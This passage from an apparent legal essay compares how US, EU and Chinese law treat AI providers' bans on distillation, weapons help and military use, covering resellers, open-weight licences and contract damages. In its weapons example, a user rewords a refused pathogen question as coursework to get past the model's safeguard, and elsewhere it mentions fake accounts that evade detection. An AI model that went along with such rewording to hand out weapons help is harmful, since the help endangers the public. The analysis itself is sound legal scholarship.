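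The Supreme People's Court then chose the case as a model for other courts (China IP Law Update, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). A provider would quote the reasoning about saved effort, since Yiruike avoided the cost of making training data and training a model, and then competed for the same users. Distillation saves much of the same cost. But Yiruike used Douyin's actual structure and parameters, while a distiller calculates its own parameters and may choose a different structure.

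Beijing's *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), an official collection of technology cases, warns against reading the Douyin ruling too broadly. It says unfair-competition law is not a universal solution for new technology, and accepts that models may legitimately resemble each other when developers build on public techniques or make lawful improvements. Liu Jianchen (刘建臣, 2025), in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, goes further, arguing that courts overprotect businesses under the general clause. He would limit the clause to conduct that substantially replaces a business in its main market, leaving side markets and by-products open to competitors. His test would still prohibit a distilled chatbot sold to the provider's own customers, but would allow a small model that sorts a company's invoices.

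A provider's terms can also support an unfair competition claim. In one case, a company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it under an open-source licence. Another company offered those 200 hours for download on its own site. The Beijing courts found unfair competition and awarded 102,300 yuan, although the published recordings were no longer secret and the collection wasn't original enough for copyright. They treated compliance with the licence as an important factor in judging business ethics. On that reasoning, breaking a training ban could count against a distiller under Article 2 even if the provider never sued on the contract.

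The 2025 revision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15 of that year, added Article 13(3), which prohibits businesses from using fraud, coercion, circumvention of technical measures or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds (Feng, Deng and Xue, 2026, *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act*). The ban applies only if the conduct also harms the other business and disrupts competition. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) criticizes the revision for offering no guidance on distillation.

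It is unclear whether a model's answers are data the provider "lawfully holds". An answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it, and the terms usually give it to the customer. The provider could argue that it holds the answers in its stored logs, or that the answers are a way of extracting value from the model, but the wording fits a shop's product listings much better.

The closest Chinese precedent for mass querying is a case about product listings. CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) reports in *绕开电商平台风控机制爬取知名电商平台数据 法院判赔500万* that a price-comparison company and others collected data from two linked shopping platforms by imitating ordinary users and evading the platforms' risk controls. They also intercepted some shoppers' cookies, the small files that identify a browser to a site. A court in Ningbo awarded the platforms 5 million yuan of the 20 million they claimed.

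Trade secret law helps less with distillation, because a provider doesn't keep its answers secret from the customers who buy them. But it has produced a useful approach to evidence. Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu (吴丽丽 and 郑天禹, 2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, describe a Supreme People's Court ruling of December 2025 about software that recognizes where a fingertip points on a page. The plaintiff took seventeen months to develop it, using nearly a million labelled images. A company founded by its former technology chief had an equivalent product in under two months. Because of that speed and the founder's access to the secrets, the court required the new company to prove that it had obtained its training data lawfully, and it couldn't. A judge who applied the same reasoning to distillation would spare a provider much of the work of proving what a rival trained on.

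### The training example in Europe and China

If the company opens an API account in its own name and pays for every answer, the provider would probably win a contract claim in the EU. The user-rights directives don't help a commercial distiller, and the company would need market evidence to prove a competition-law defence. If German law governs the contract, the provider would also have to justify the ban under section 307 of the German Civil Code.

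In China, a domestic provider suing the same company would have to deal with Article 850, and I think it would win on the classification point more often than not.

The provider's unfair-competition claim would be weaker, because the company paid for the answers and deceived nobody. The provider would have to rely on the company's breach of its terms and on the money the company saved.

Fake accounts improve a provider's chances in both the EU and China. A European provider can sue over the access clauses, which raise fewer competition questions than the training ban. In China, using false identities looks like fraud, and spreading requests among accounts to avoid detection looks like bypassing technical measures, so the Ningbo ruling is a close comparison. An American provider that doesn't offer its models in China would have more trouble using Chinese unfair-competition law, because it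 would have to show that the distiller disrupted competition there.

The table compares these results with American law, where Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* describes a "haze of uncertainty" around distillation. "Settled" means legislation or a top court has answered the question, "likely" means rulings on similar questions or clear principles point one way, and "untested" means neither is true.

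| Question | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lack of copyright in outputs defeat the ban? | Untested; courts disagree in similar cases | Likely no, following *Ryanair* | Likely no |
| Can a provider enforce the ban against an honest business customer? | Untested; better odds in California than in New York | Likely yes | Untested; Article 850 is the main risk |
| Can a provider win against a customer who uses fake accounts? | Likely yes, under the access clauses | Likely yes, under the access clauses | Likely yes, also for unfair competition |
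| Can terms forbid studying a lawfully obtained copy of a program? | Likely yes | Settled: no | Untested |
| Does a training ban break competition law? | Likely no | Untested | Untested |

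## Bans on weapons help and other dangerous uses

Bans on dangerous uses protect other people and have much better legal prospects than training bans, which courts may hesitate to enforce partly because they mainly protect a provider's business. Dangerous-use bans may add little to existing law, since building a mass-casualty weapon is already a serious crime in the US, the EU and China. Their main benefit is that they let a provider act earlier, on questions and half-formed plans that a prosecutor often couldn't charge.

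### Which uses providers ban

In his 2024 survey, Klyman sorted the restrictions in 30 developers' policies into 127 categories. More than 40 of these concerned content that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud or malware, and all 30 policies also banned unlawful content in general. Anthropic named 69 uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6. Developers that release their weights averaged 24.5 bans, compared with 20 for those that don't. Klyman suggests that developers may lose less from a ban when they can't enforce it against individual users.

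More policies named misinformation or disinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21). Klyman infers that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation is that child sexual abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, so a general ban on unlawful content covers it, while most misinformation is legal, so a developer has to name it to ban it.

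These counts date from April 2024, when explicit weapons bans were scarce, and are a poor guide to what the leading providers forbid now. Anthropic's earlier policy banned weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The 2025 version added high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons by name, according to the news report *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The version in force since November 2026 is more detailed still, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new examples are based on misuse the company saw over the past year, including in weapons development. OpenAI covers the subject in one line, which includes conventional weapons.

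### What the contract reaches first

Section 175 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, but an attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime, and asking a chatbot questions usually won't qualify. Conspiracy requires a second person, so a lone user can't conspire with a model.

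EU law applies at an earlier stage if the user is planning terrorism. The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires most member states to punish people who receive instruction in making weapons or hazardous substances in order to commit a terrorist offence. Under its preamble, self-study on the internet counts if the person actively seeks the knowledge and intends such an offence. The directive does not cover someone who wants to poison a relative, although national laws on murder and poisons still apply.

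China's Criminal Law has the widest rule as written. Article 22 punishes preparation for crimes in general, which means obtaining the tools or creating the conditions for a crime, though the court may reduce or waive the sentence. Collecting instructions for making a pathogen arguably creates the conditions for using it.

The table compares these rules with Anthropic's policy, assuming the person uses its model at each step.

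| Conduct | Anthropic's policy | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to grow a pathogen, out of curiosity | No breach | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Asks the same question to plan an attack | Breach | Usually not yet a crime | A crime if the aim is terrorist | Punishable as preparation, at least in theory |
| Rewords a refused question to get past the safeguard | Probably a breach, whatever the aim | Legal in itself | Legal in itself | Legal in itself |
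| Acquires the pathogen for use as a weapon | Breach | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Makes a virus more transmissible in approved research | Breach, read literally | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The ban on bypassing safeguards matters most in the weapons example. If the user had asked only his original question, the provider would have to prove what he wanted the answer for. Once he rewords the refused question as coursework, the provider can rely on its logs of the refusal and the rewording. In an American civil case, the provider only has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Chinese civil courts require a high probability and German ones require the judge's firm conviction, so the provider's advantage over a prosecutor is smaller there.

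Bans this broad can cover lawful work. Section 175, the US biological weapons statute, excludes bona fide research and other peaceful purposes. Anthropic forbids users to modify a biological agent's transmissibility, and the weapons section of its policy has no research exception, although the section on computer intrusion has one for authorized security work. A virologist with a lawful, approved project could therefore breach the contract. If Anthropic has approved her for looser safeguards, a court would probably treat that as permission for the research too, but this isn't in the policy. OpenAI's ban would likewise cover a licensed rifle maker unless OpenAI granted an exception.

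A company can also enforce its contract terms on weaker suspicion than a criminal conviction requires. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone trying to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence", although a potential plan would not be enough to convict anyone.

Export controls work very differently. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cyber Security News reported that the department relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic then cut off every user. The department ended the order on June 30, eighteen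 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a provider "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from abroad.

Unlike a weapons ban, the order applied restrictions based on nationality rather than purpose. An American planning an attack would not have needed a licence under it, while a Danish schoolteacher would have. But the order bound Anthropic whether or not any customer had agreed to any terms, which no usage restriction can do.

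### Why courts should enforce these bans

American judges refuse to enforce contracts that violate public policy. That rule threatens training bans, because they restrain competition, but it supports a ban on weapons help. Copyright preemption is also less of a threat to such a ban, because a contract claim is more likely to survive preemption if it concerns something other than copying. Henderson and Lemley think many dangerous-use bans meet that test. For example, a ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety.

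They test the idea on a harder case, in which a group uses ChatGPT without logging in to run a disinformation campaign. The group copies strangers' social media posts into the model and posts its answers as replies. Newspapers blame OpenAI, which sues the group for breach of contract. The group only copied and published text that OpenAI doesn't own, which suggests that copyright law preempts the contract claim. OpenAI could answer that it objects to the purpose of the publication and the damage to the company.

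Henderson and Lemley find some support for that answer in Ninth Circuit cases on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company printed an old photograph of some surfers. The surfers' claim survived because the company also built a surf-themed advertising campaign around the photograph, identified the men by name and sold the same shirts they were wearing.

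A weapons ban is easier to defend than a disinformation ban because the harm doesn't depend on publishing anything. A person can follow instructions for growing a pathogen without copying the text. The US Supreme Court held in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a case about a bookkeeping system, that copyright in a book doesn't give its owner control over the method the book describes. A provider that forbids people to carry out certain instructions is therefore claiming a right that copyright doesn't grant.

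Other terms that providers present as rules on responsible use would be harder to enforce. The image generator Midjourney once warned users that it would "come find" anyone who cost it money by knowingly infringing someone else's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think a contract suit over that term would resemble the claims that failed in *ML Genius* and *X v. Bright Data*, because the term concerns copying.

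They are less confident about conflict preemption, where a judge asks whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Even a safety term gives a provider some private control over models and outputs that may belong to nobody, and Judge Alsup's reasoning in *X* could extend to such a term. They answer that he exempted privacy laws because privacy lies outside copyright's concerns, and that safety deserves the same treatment unless a company uses it as a guise for a commercial restriction. OpenAI justifies its training ban on safety grounds, which invites that suspicion.

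The doubt looks small for a weapons ban. Of Alsup's objections to X's terms, only the one about restricting information that Congress had left free has much force here, because scientists have published a good deal of what a model can explain about pathogens. But the ban only stops people from using the provider's model for a particular purpose, and they can still read the papers. Alsup's complaint about terms imposed on millions of people also applies to a weapons ban, but he raised it against a company that wanted to sell the data itself.

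The user in the weapons example would therefore gain little by arguing preemption in the US, and neither the EU nor China has an equivalent doctrine. He would do better to dispute the facts and insist that he really was a student, because the ban's validity is probably the strongest part of the provider's case.

### Statutes that rely on usage terms

Some legislation, such as the EU's AI Act, gives these terms effects that don't depend on a breach-of-contract suit. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request, and to supply information to companies that build the model into their own products. Under Annexes XI and XII, both the documentation and the information must include "the acceptable use policies applicable". Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses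 systemic risk.

A provider need not enforce its policy, but misdescribing it can lead to a fine. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or supplying misleading information. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks itself, so banning weapons help is not enough.

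Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a provider's terms can change its regulatory duties. The Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally help it with information and technical access. Article 25(2) removes this duty to help if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

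The current policies of the two largest American providers probably don't go that far. Anthropic allows its models to rank job candidates or decide on loans if a qualified person reviews the result and the applicant learns that AI was used. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes decisions in these areas "without human review". Both allow high-risk uses under certain conditions, so a provider that wanted the benefit of Article 25(2) would need a clearer ban.

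The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose models give similar weight to a territorial ban. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market, including as a component of other products, a company that still builds it into a product for that market counts as the model's provider and takes on the documentation duties. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a partial exclusion may not be enough. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, withholds its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain them.

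California's AI Transparency Act also relies on contracts, though it concerns hidden markings in AI-generated images, video and audio. Henderson and Lemley treat its licensing rule as a best effort with "very little incentive to comply", because a provider may have no enforceable licence to revoke. That slightly underrates the statute, which directly orders a licensee to stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence. It also lets the state's attorney general, among others, seek an injunction against a licensee that continues. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start to August 2, 2026, and barred websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering systems that omit the markings, starting in 2027.

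China goes furthest of the three. Article 9 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to sign a service agreement with registered users setting out both sides' rights and obligations. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal through the service must act "in accordance with the law and the agreement". Besides warning the user or restricting the account, it must keep records and report the matter to the authorities. So a Chinese provider can't treat its own ban on illegal uses as optional. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and the duty to act against a user applies only to illegal activity, so an ambiguous question about a pathogen may breach the terms without triggering that duty.

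### Private terms or public law

Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes partly because legislation is subject to public oversight, while a company imposes its terms alone. Contract terms also depend on the company's interest in enforcing them, and Henderson and Lemley expect providers to enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harmful uses. Klyman adds that developers write their policies largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks, without input from users.

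Private terms also have advantages. The First Amendment stops American legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a company may refuse to let its model produce either. Klyman expects business customers to comply for fear of legal trouble, and points out that most other users don't want to generate forbidden content anyway. Henderson and Lemley themselves would like courts to enforce some narrow safety terms, but they warn against overbroad ones, such as blanket bans on medical diagnosis, because AI systems may become gatekeepers of information.

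Public law can also overreach, because a state that makes providers police their users can add any prohibitions it wants. Klyman found that Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies forbade content that endangers national security or aims at "overthrowing the socialist system", and he traces those bans to Chinese regulatory guidance.

For weapons the choice is narrower than this dispute suggests, because the worst conduct is already criminal. That leaves the early stage, such as asking about pathogens, and contract suits it fairly well. An American statute that punished such questions would catch students and novelists unless prosecutors could prove intent, and it would face a First Amendment challenge. Losing a chatbot account is a much smaller penalty, so a provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence and make some mistakes. But the user can open an account with another company the same afternoon.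 China's reporting duty addresses that problem without making the question a crime, but it also sends more people's conversations to the police.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration described a compromise in which a government agency would review and approve a model's licence before the developer released the weights. This would address the complaint that companies write the rules alone, but it would do much less about people who get a copy from someone else and never see the licence.

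## People who never agreed: resellers, buyers of outputs and downloaders

A contract binds only the people who made it, a principle lawyers call privity. A provider with valid terms may therefore have no useful contract claim if the person causing the harm got the model or its answers from someone else.

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, while property rights and copyright also bind people who did not. If a thief sells a bicycle, the owner can reclaim it from a buyer who paid a fair price and never promised the owner anything. European and Chinese law make the same distinction. German lawyers call the limit on contracts the relativity of obligations, and Article 465 of China's Civil Code limits a contract's binding force to its parties unless another law provides otherwise.

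AI providers probably have no property rights in their models' outputs and perhaps none in the weights, so they have to rely on contractual promises. The table shows how far those promises apply in four situations.

| Situation | Who breaks the terms | Who is out of reach | What might close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company resells API access | The reseller | The reseller's customers | Agency, if the reseller acted for a particular customer |
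| Someone misuses a product built on the model | Possibly the company that built it | The end user | Terms that the company must pass on |
| A firm buys a dataset of model answers | Usually the seller | The buyer | A claim for inducing breach |
| A developer uses a re-uploaded model with no licence attached | Whoever removed the licence | The developer | Copyright in the weights, if any exists |

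### Resellers and the people behind them

A company that opens an API account and sells access without permission is the easiest of these parties to sue, because it accepted the terms that forbid resale. Anthropic's commercial terms also make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, as Variant notes. If a reseller's customer, who has promised Anthropic nothing, uses Claude to plan an attack with a pathogen, Anthropic can therefore pursue the reseller for that as well as for the resale.

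Agency law sometimes lets the provider pursue that customer. An agent makes contracts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In the US, a principal who authorized a contract is generally a party to it even if the agent never mentioned him. If a developer tells a middleman to open twenty accounts and run its prompts, the provider can argue that the developer is the real customer and has accepted the training ban. Article 926 of China's Civil Code similarly lets the other side choose to pursue the principal instead when a middleman fails to perform because of the principal. German law is less helpful to providers, because under section 164 of its Civil Code a person who doesn't make clear that he is acting for someone else normally contracts for himself.

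The argument fails in all three systems if the reseller bought access for itself and sold it to whoever paid, as a shop does. The commercial proxy services Anthropic has complained about look more like shops than agents.

### End users of a customer's product

Suppose a student uses a tutoring app built on Claude and gets it to explain how to grow a pathogen for an attack. He accepted the tutoring company's terms and may never have seen Anthropic's. He has broken the tutoring company's rules if they prohibit this. The company may have broken its own agreement with Anthropic by letting him do it.

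Providers can require customers to include the provider's restrictions in their own terms with users. Variant expects American labs to limit public access to their best models and sell more to businesses, partly because a business deal always gives the lab a company it can sue, and the lab can require that company to include its restrictions in contracts with users.

Passing a term on to the student doesn't by itself let the provider sue him, because he made his promise to the tutoring company. The provider would have to be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider to whom the parties meant to give an enforceable right. California's Supreme Court took a narrow view of this in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), where an employee sued the company that ran her employer's payroll. She had to show that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the payroll contract, and she couldn't. A student who signs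 up for tutoring has even less interest in benefiting Anthropic than an employer has in benefiting its employees.

Explicit wording would mostly solve this. Apple already requires app developers to state in their user agreements that Apple is a third-party beneficiary and may enforce the agreement against the user. AI providers could require the same clause. Section 328 of Germany's Civil Code and Article 522 of China's also let the parties to a contract give an outsider a direct claim. Irish law largely keeps the older rule that only the parties can sue. Any term passed on this way would still have to comply with the consumer law that protects the student.

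A provider will usually get quicker results from its customer. The tutoring company can see and close the student's account, and it has a strong reason to do so if it could otherwise lose access to Claude.

### Buying answers instead of collecting them

The company in the training example could buy its training material from others instead of opening an account. Variant describes some possible suppliers, such as a service that passes customers' requests to Anthropic's API and keeps the answers, or a browser add-on through which users sell their chats. Henderson and Lemley add that paid data labelers and ordinary platform users put model outputs into datasets without telling anyone, so a developer may unknowingly train on them.

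The seller is more likely to be in breach now than when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They thought a user who ran queries for someone else would often break no rule, since providers generally let users share the model's answers. Anthropic's terms now prohibit helping anyone else build a competing model, and OpenAI's November 2026 policy covers answers that a user later hands over for training. But the seller may be an individual with little money, and suing him doesn't stop the buyer's model.

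Someone who buys AI outputs from another user has promised the provider nothing. American courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a physical object or a copy of a program against later owners, but Henderson and Lemley see nothing comparable for AI outputs, which reach the user as plain text with no contract attached. A buyer with its own account, as many AI companies probably have, does have a contract with the provider. Even then, OpenAI's consumer terms define output as what a user receives in response to their own input, so the ban on training doesn't clearly cover answers bought from others.

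The provider's best claim against an outsider is for inducing a breach of contract, which American courts usually call tortious interference. In California, it must prove that:

- it had a valid contract with the seller;
- the buyer knew about the contract;
- the buyer acted deliberately to bring about a breach, or knew that one was almost certain to follow;
- the seller did break the contract;
- the provider suffered a loss as a result.

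A developer that commissions 100,000 Claude answers to its own prompts fits this description well, since anyone in the industry knows about training bans, but one that downloads a mixed dataset from a public website does not.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that sold a program for playing the game World of Warcraft automatically, which the players' terms forbade. The court held that copyright law didn't preempt the game maker's interference claim under Arizona law, but it ordered a trial because the parties disputed facts relevant to whether the seller had acted improperly. The preemption ruling helps AI providers, but the buyer of a dataset has other defences. If a court holds the training ban itself preempted, the seller has broken no enforceable promise. The buyer could also cite *Ixchel v. Biogen*, in which California's Supreme Court required independently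 wrongful conduct, such as fraud, for interference with a contract that either side may end at will. The provider would answer that the buyer paid for a breach, not a lawful termination. Reddit's interference claim against Anthropic, which the federal judge didn't treat as a copyright claim, rests on privacy promises to users, and a training ban doesn't protect any similar promise.

German law is stricter with claimants. In 2008, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on football tickets that the Hamburg club HSV had sold under terms barring commercial resale. It held that ticket dealers acted unfairly when they bought from the club while hiding their plan to resell, but not when they advertised for tickets and bought them from fans, because profiting from someone else's breach is not unfair in itself. By the same reasoning, a company could probably advertise in Germany for existing Claude conversations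 and train on what it received. It would have a weaker defence if it paid people to open accounts and collect answers on request.

China's Civil Code has no specific rule on inducing a breach of contract. A Chinese provider would do better under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which applies to competitors whether or not they signed anything. The provider's terms could still count as evidence, as the licence did in the speech-recordings case. The law helps against a rival developer but not against someone who wants a weapon, because that person isn't a competitor.

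Each further step between the provider and the trainer weakens the provider's position. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot disputes. Moonshot then published the weights. An American company that trains on an open model like Kimi K3 doesn't use Anthropic's systems, and it can't have induced a breach that happened before it got involved. Variant says Thinking Machines, an American lab, has distilled open Chinese models. It expects the leading labs to ask Congress or the government for help because contract and copyright claims against such companies are weak.

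### Why open-weight licences are weakest

Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences. Suppose someone re-uploads Llama 2 without the licence file, and a developer downloads the copy. The re-uploader is in breach, because Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement and a copyright notice. The licence also provides that anyone who uses any part of the model accepts it. But the developer saw no licence, so the case that they agreed to it is even weaker than with a browsewrap, which at least has a link to the terms.

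Meta could notify the developer of its terms, but knowing the terms bound Verio in *Register.com v. Verio* because it kept coming back for data. The developer already has the whole model on his own disk and takes nothing more from Meta.

Ordinary open-source software also spreads among strangers, and copyright makes its licences enforceable. The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), decided by the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent disputes. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that gave away DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model trains. Its Artistic License let anyone copy, change and distribute the code, "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company put parts of the code into a competing commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the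 changes.

The trial judge thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. That mattered because the parties later accepted that there might be no way to calculate contract damages for a free program. Courts in California also then presumed irreparable harm, which supports an injunction, in cases of copyright infringement but not breach of contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed with the judge, distinguishing a covenant, which is a promise made alongside a licence, from a condition, which limits the permission itself. A user who breaks a covenant breaches a contract, but one who breaks a condition is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. Under California law the words "provided that" usually create a condition. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider the injunction. The parties eventually agreed to drop a later appeal, which the Federal Circuit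 dismissed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2010).

Nobody in that case disputed that Jacobsen owned a copyright. If model weights have no copyright, anyone may copy them without a licence, so withdrawing the licence can't force a person who ignores its terms to stop. Meta has copyright in some of the code it publishes with its models, but developers can run the weights with other people's software.

Even if weights were copyrighted, the safety terms might not count as conditions. The Llama 2 licence clearly makes its 700-million-user limit a condition, since a company above the limit is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta agrees. Its safety rules are worded more like promises, stating that use of the model "must comply" with the law and adhere to the acceptable use policy. Even breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the breach concerns something copyright controls,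 such as copying or distribution, as the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard*. Otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement. Using a model to plan an attack is not obviously copying. A training ban is closer to copyright's subject, but Variant warns that using a copyright to block competing products can amount to misuse, which makes the copyright unenforceable while the misuse lasts.

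European and Chinese courts would face the same obstacle. A Munich court enforced the GNU General Public License, an open-source licence, in 2004, and a Shenzhen court did so in 2021, but both relied on copyright in code that people had written.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper published that June by six Chinese researchers (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). They had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

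The Llama 2 policy bans any use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage, so there was little doubt about the breach if the policy applied. There is some doubt about which licence applied, because Reuters called the model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, and Llama 2 came out that July. The model Meta released in February was the first Llama, which it shared only with approved researchers and which leaked online within about a week. Anyone who worked from a leaked copy had not agreed to any licence.

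If the researchers did accept the Llama 2 licence, Meta could have terminated it, which would have obliged them to delete the model, and could have sued in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the licence. A judge would probably have found the military ban valid. But Meta would have needed to identify who accepted the licence, serve papers on a Chinese military institute, and check that the institute had deleted every copy. It would also have risked a ruling that it had no copyright in the model. Henderson and Lemley think this sort of risk helps explain why providers don't sue.

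Meta told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and it doesn't appear to have taken anyone to court. Meta could not have detected the use itself because, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what comes back. ChatBIT became public because its makers published a paper about it.

The damage may have been small. The researchers had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters couldn't confirm what the tool could do.

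Three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. It reportedly extended access to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This was legal because a licensor can permit what it has forbidden, although Startup Daily thought it appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. Meta now invites government agencies, in its FAQ, to ask for exceptions. The change also showed that the ban had been most likely to deter American contractors whose lawyers read licences.

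Meta kept the military ban in its next generation of models. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also forbids users to remove usage restrictions or other safety measures, but a developer who does so on his own computer is no easier to detect.

Meta's 2026 releases moved away from the Llama licence. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own machines, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows any use. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta dropped the acceptable use annex and the 700-million-user limit, and interprets the change as an attempt to attract companies that won't build products on a licence with conditions.

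In October, Meta released a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". For safety, the announcement cites extra training before release and tests against Meta's own risk thresholds. The model runs on two desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a hosting company that might notice a breach of the licence.

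## What a court can order after a breach

The usual remedy for breach of contract is expectation damages, meaning money that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a supplier fails to deliver steel and the buyer has to pay $10,000 more elsewhere, the supplier owes $10,000. Expectation damages are poorly suited to enforcing AI safety restrictions because they cover only the provider's own loss. When a user breaks a contractual ban on using AI for weapons and carries out an attack, nearly all the harm falls on victims who have no contract with the user.

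### Two worked examples

Both calculations use invented figures. In the weapons example, the user pays $20 a month, and the provider closes his account in the third month after a reviewer has spent two hours on his conversations at $150 an hour. The provider can't count later fees as a loss, because the user could have cancelled at any time. Its provable loss is about $300, and in an American court it would normally have to pay its own lawyers many times that.

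If he injures 40 people and their treatment costs $8 million, the provider's loss is still about $300, unless the victims sue the provider and win. The provider could then try to recover from him what it paid them, but a man in prison for such an attack is unlikely to have $8 million.

In the training example, a rival pays $200,000 for ten million answers, or two cents each, which cost the provider $120,000 to produce. A rival that wanted the answers only for training would have bought none if it had kept its promise, so the provider gained $80,000 on the sale. Any loss it claims has to come from customers who left for the rival's model. The table shows how that claim could shrink as the rival's lawyers challenge it.

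| Finding | Provider's loss |
|---|---|
| 500 customers left, each worth $4,000 a year in profit for two years | $4,000,000 |
| 200 of them would have left for other companies anyway | $2,400,000 |
| The rival could have built an equally good model lawfully six months later | $600,000 |
| The provider made $80,000 on the answers | $520,000 |

American courts award lost profits only if the plaintiff proves with reasonable certainty that it lost them and roughly how much. The California Supreme Court (2012) applied this rule in *Sargon v. University of Southern California*. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, blamed the university for a botched clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits by comparing Sargon with the six industry leaders, although even the smallest of them had about ten times Sargon's revenue. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate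 as speculative.

A large AI provider can prove lost profits more easily because it can use its sales records to show what it would have earned. Once it proves that it lost something, it may estimate the amount, especially if the defendant's conduct made the loss hard to calculate. It is harder to show that customers left because the rival trained on the ten million answers, and not because of the rival's other training data, engineers or prices.

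Judges in Germany and China have more freedom than American judges in setting damages. German procedure lets a judge estimate a loss after weighing all the circumstances. In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2023 interpretation lets a judge consider the breaching party's profit if the other side's lost profit is hard to determine. American courts rarely take away a contract breaker's profits, although an influential restatement of the law would allow it for some deliberate breaches.

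A provider's own terms may limit the award further. Anthropic caps liability at twelve months' fees, which would be $200,000 here. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that such caps can't protect a party that wilfully injures another but can limit liability for a pure breach of contract. The cap would therefore probably protect a rival that used its own name, but might not protect one that committed fraud. German and Chinese law don't let a party exclude liability in advance for loss it causes deliberately.

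### Losses the customer could foresee

Contract damages also exclude losses that the parties couldn't have foreseen when they made the contract. A federal court in California ruled against X on this ground in March 2024, in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. The center, a nonprofit, had scraped posts from X and reported that the platform was earning money from previously banned accounts. Advertisers paused their spending, and X claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in damages.

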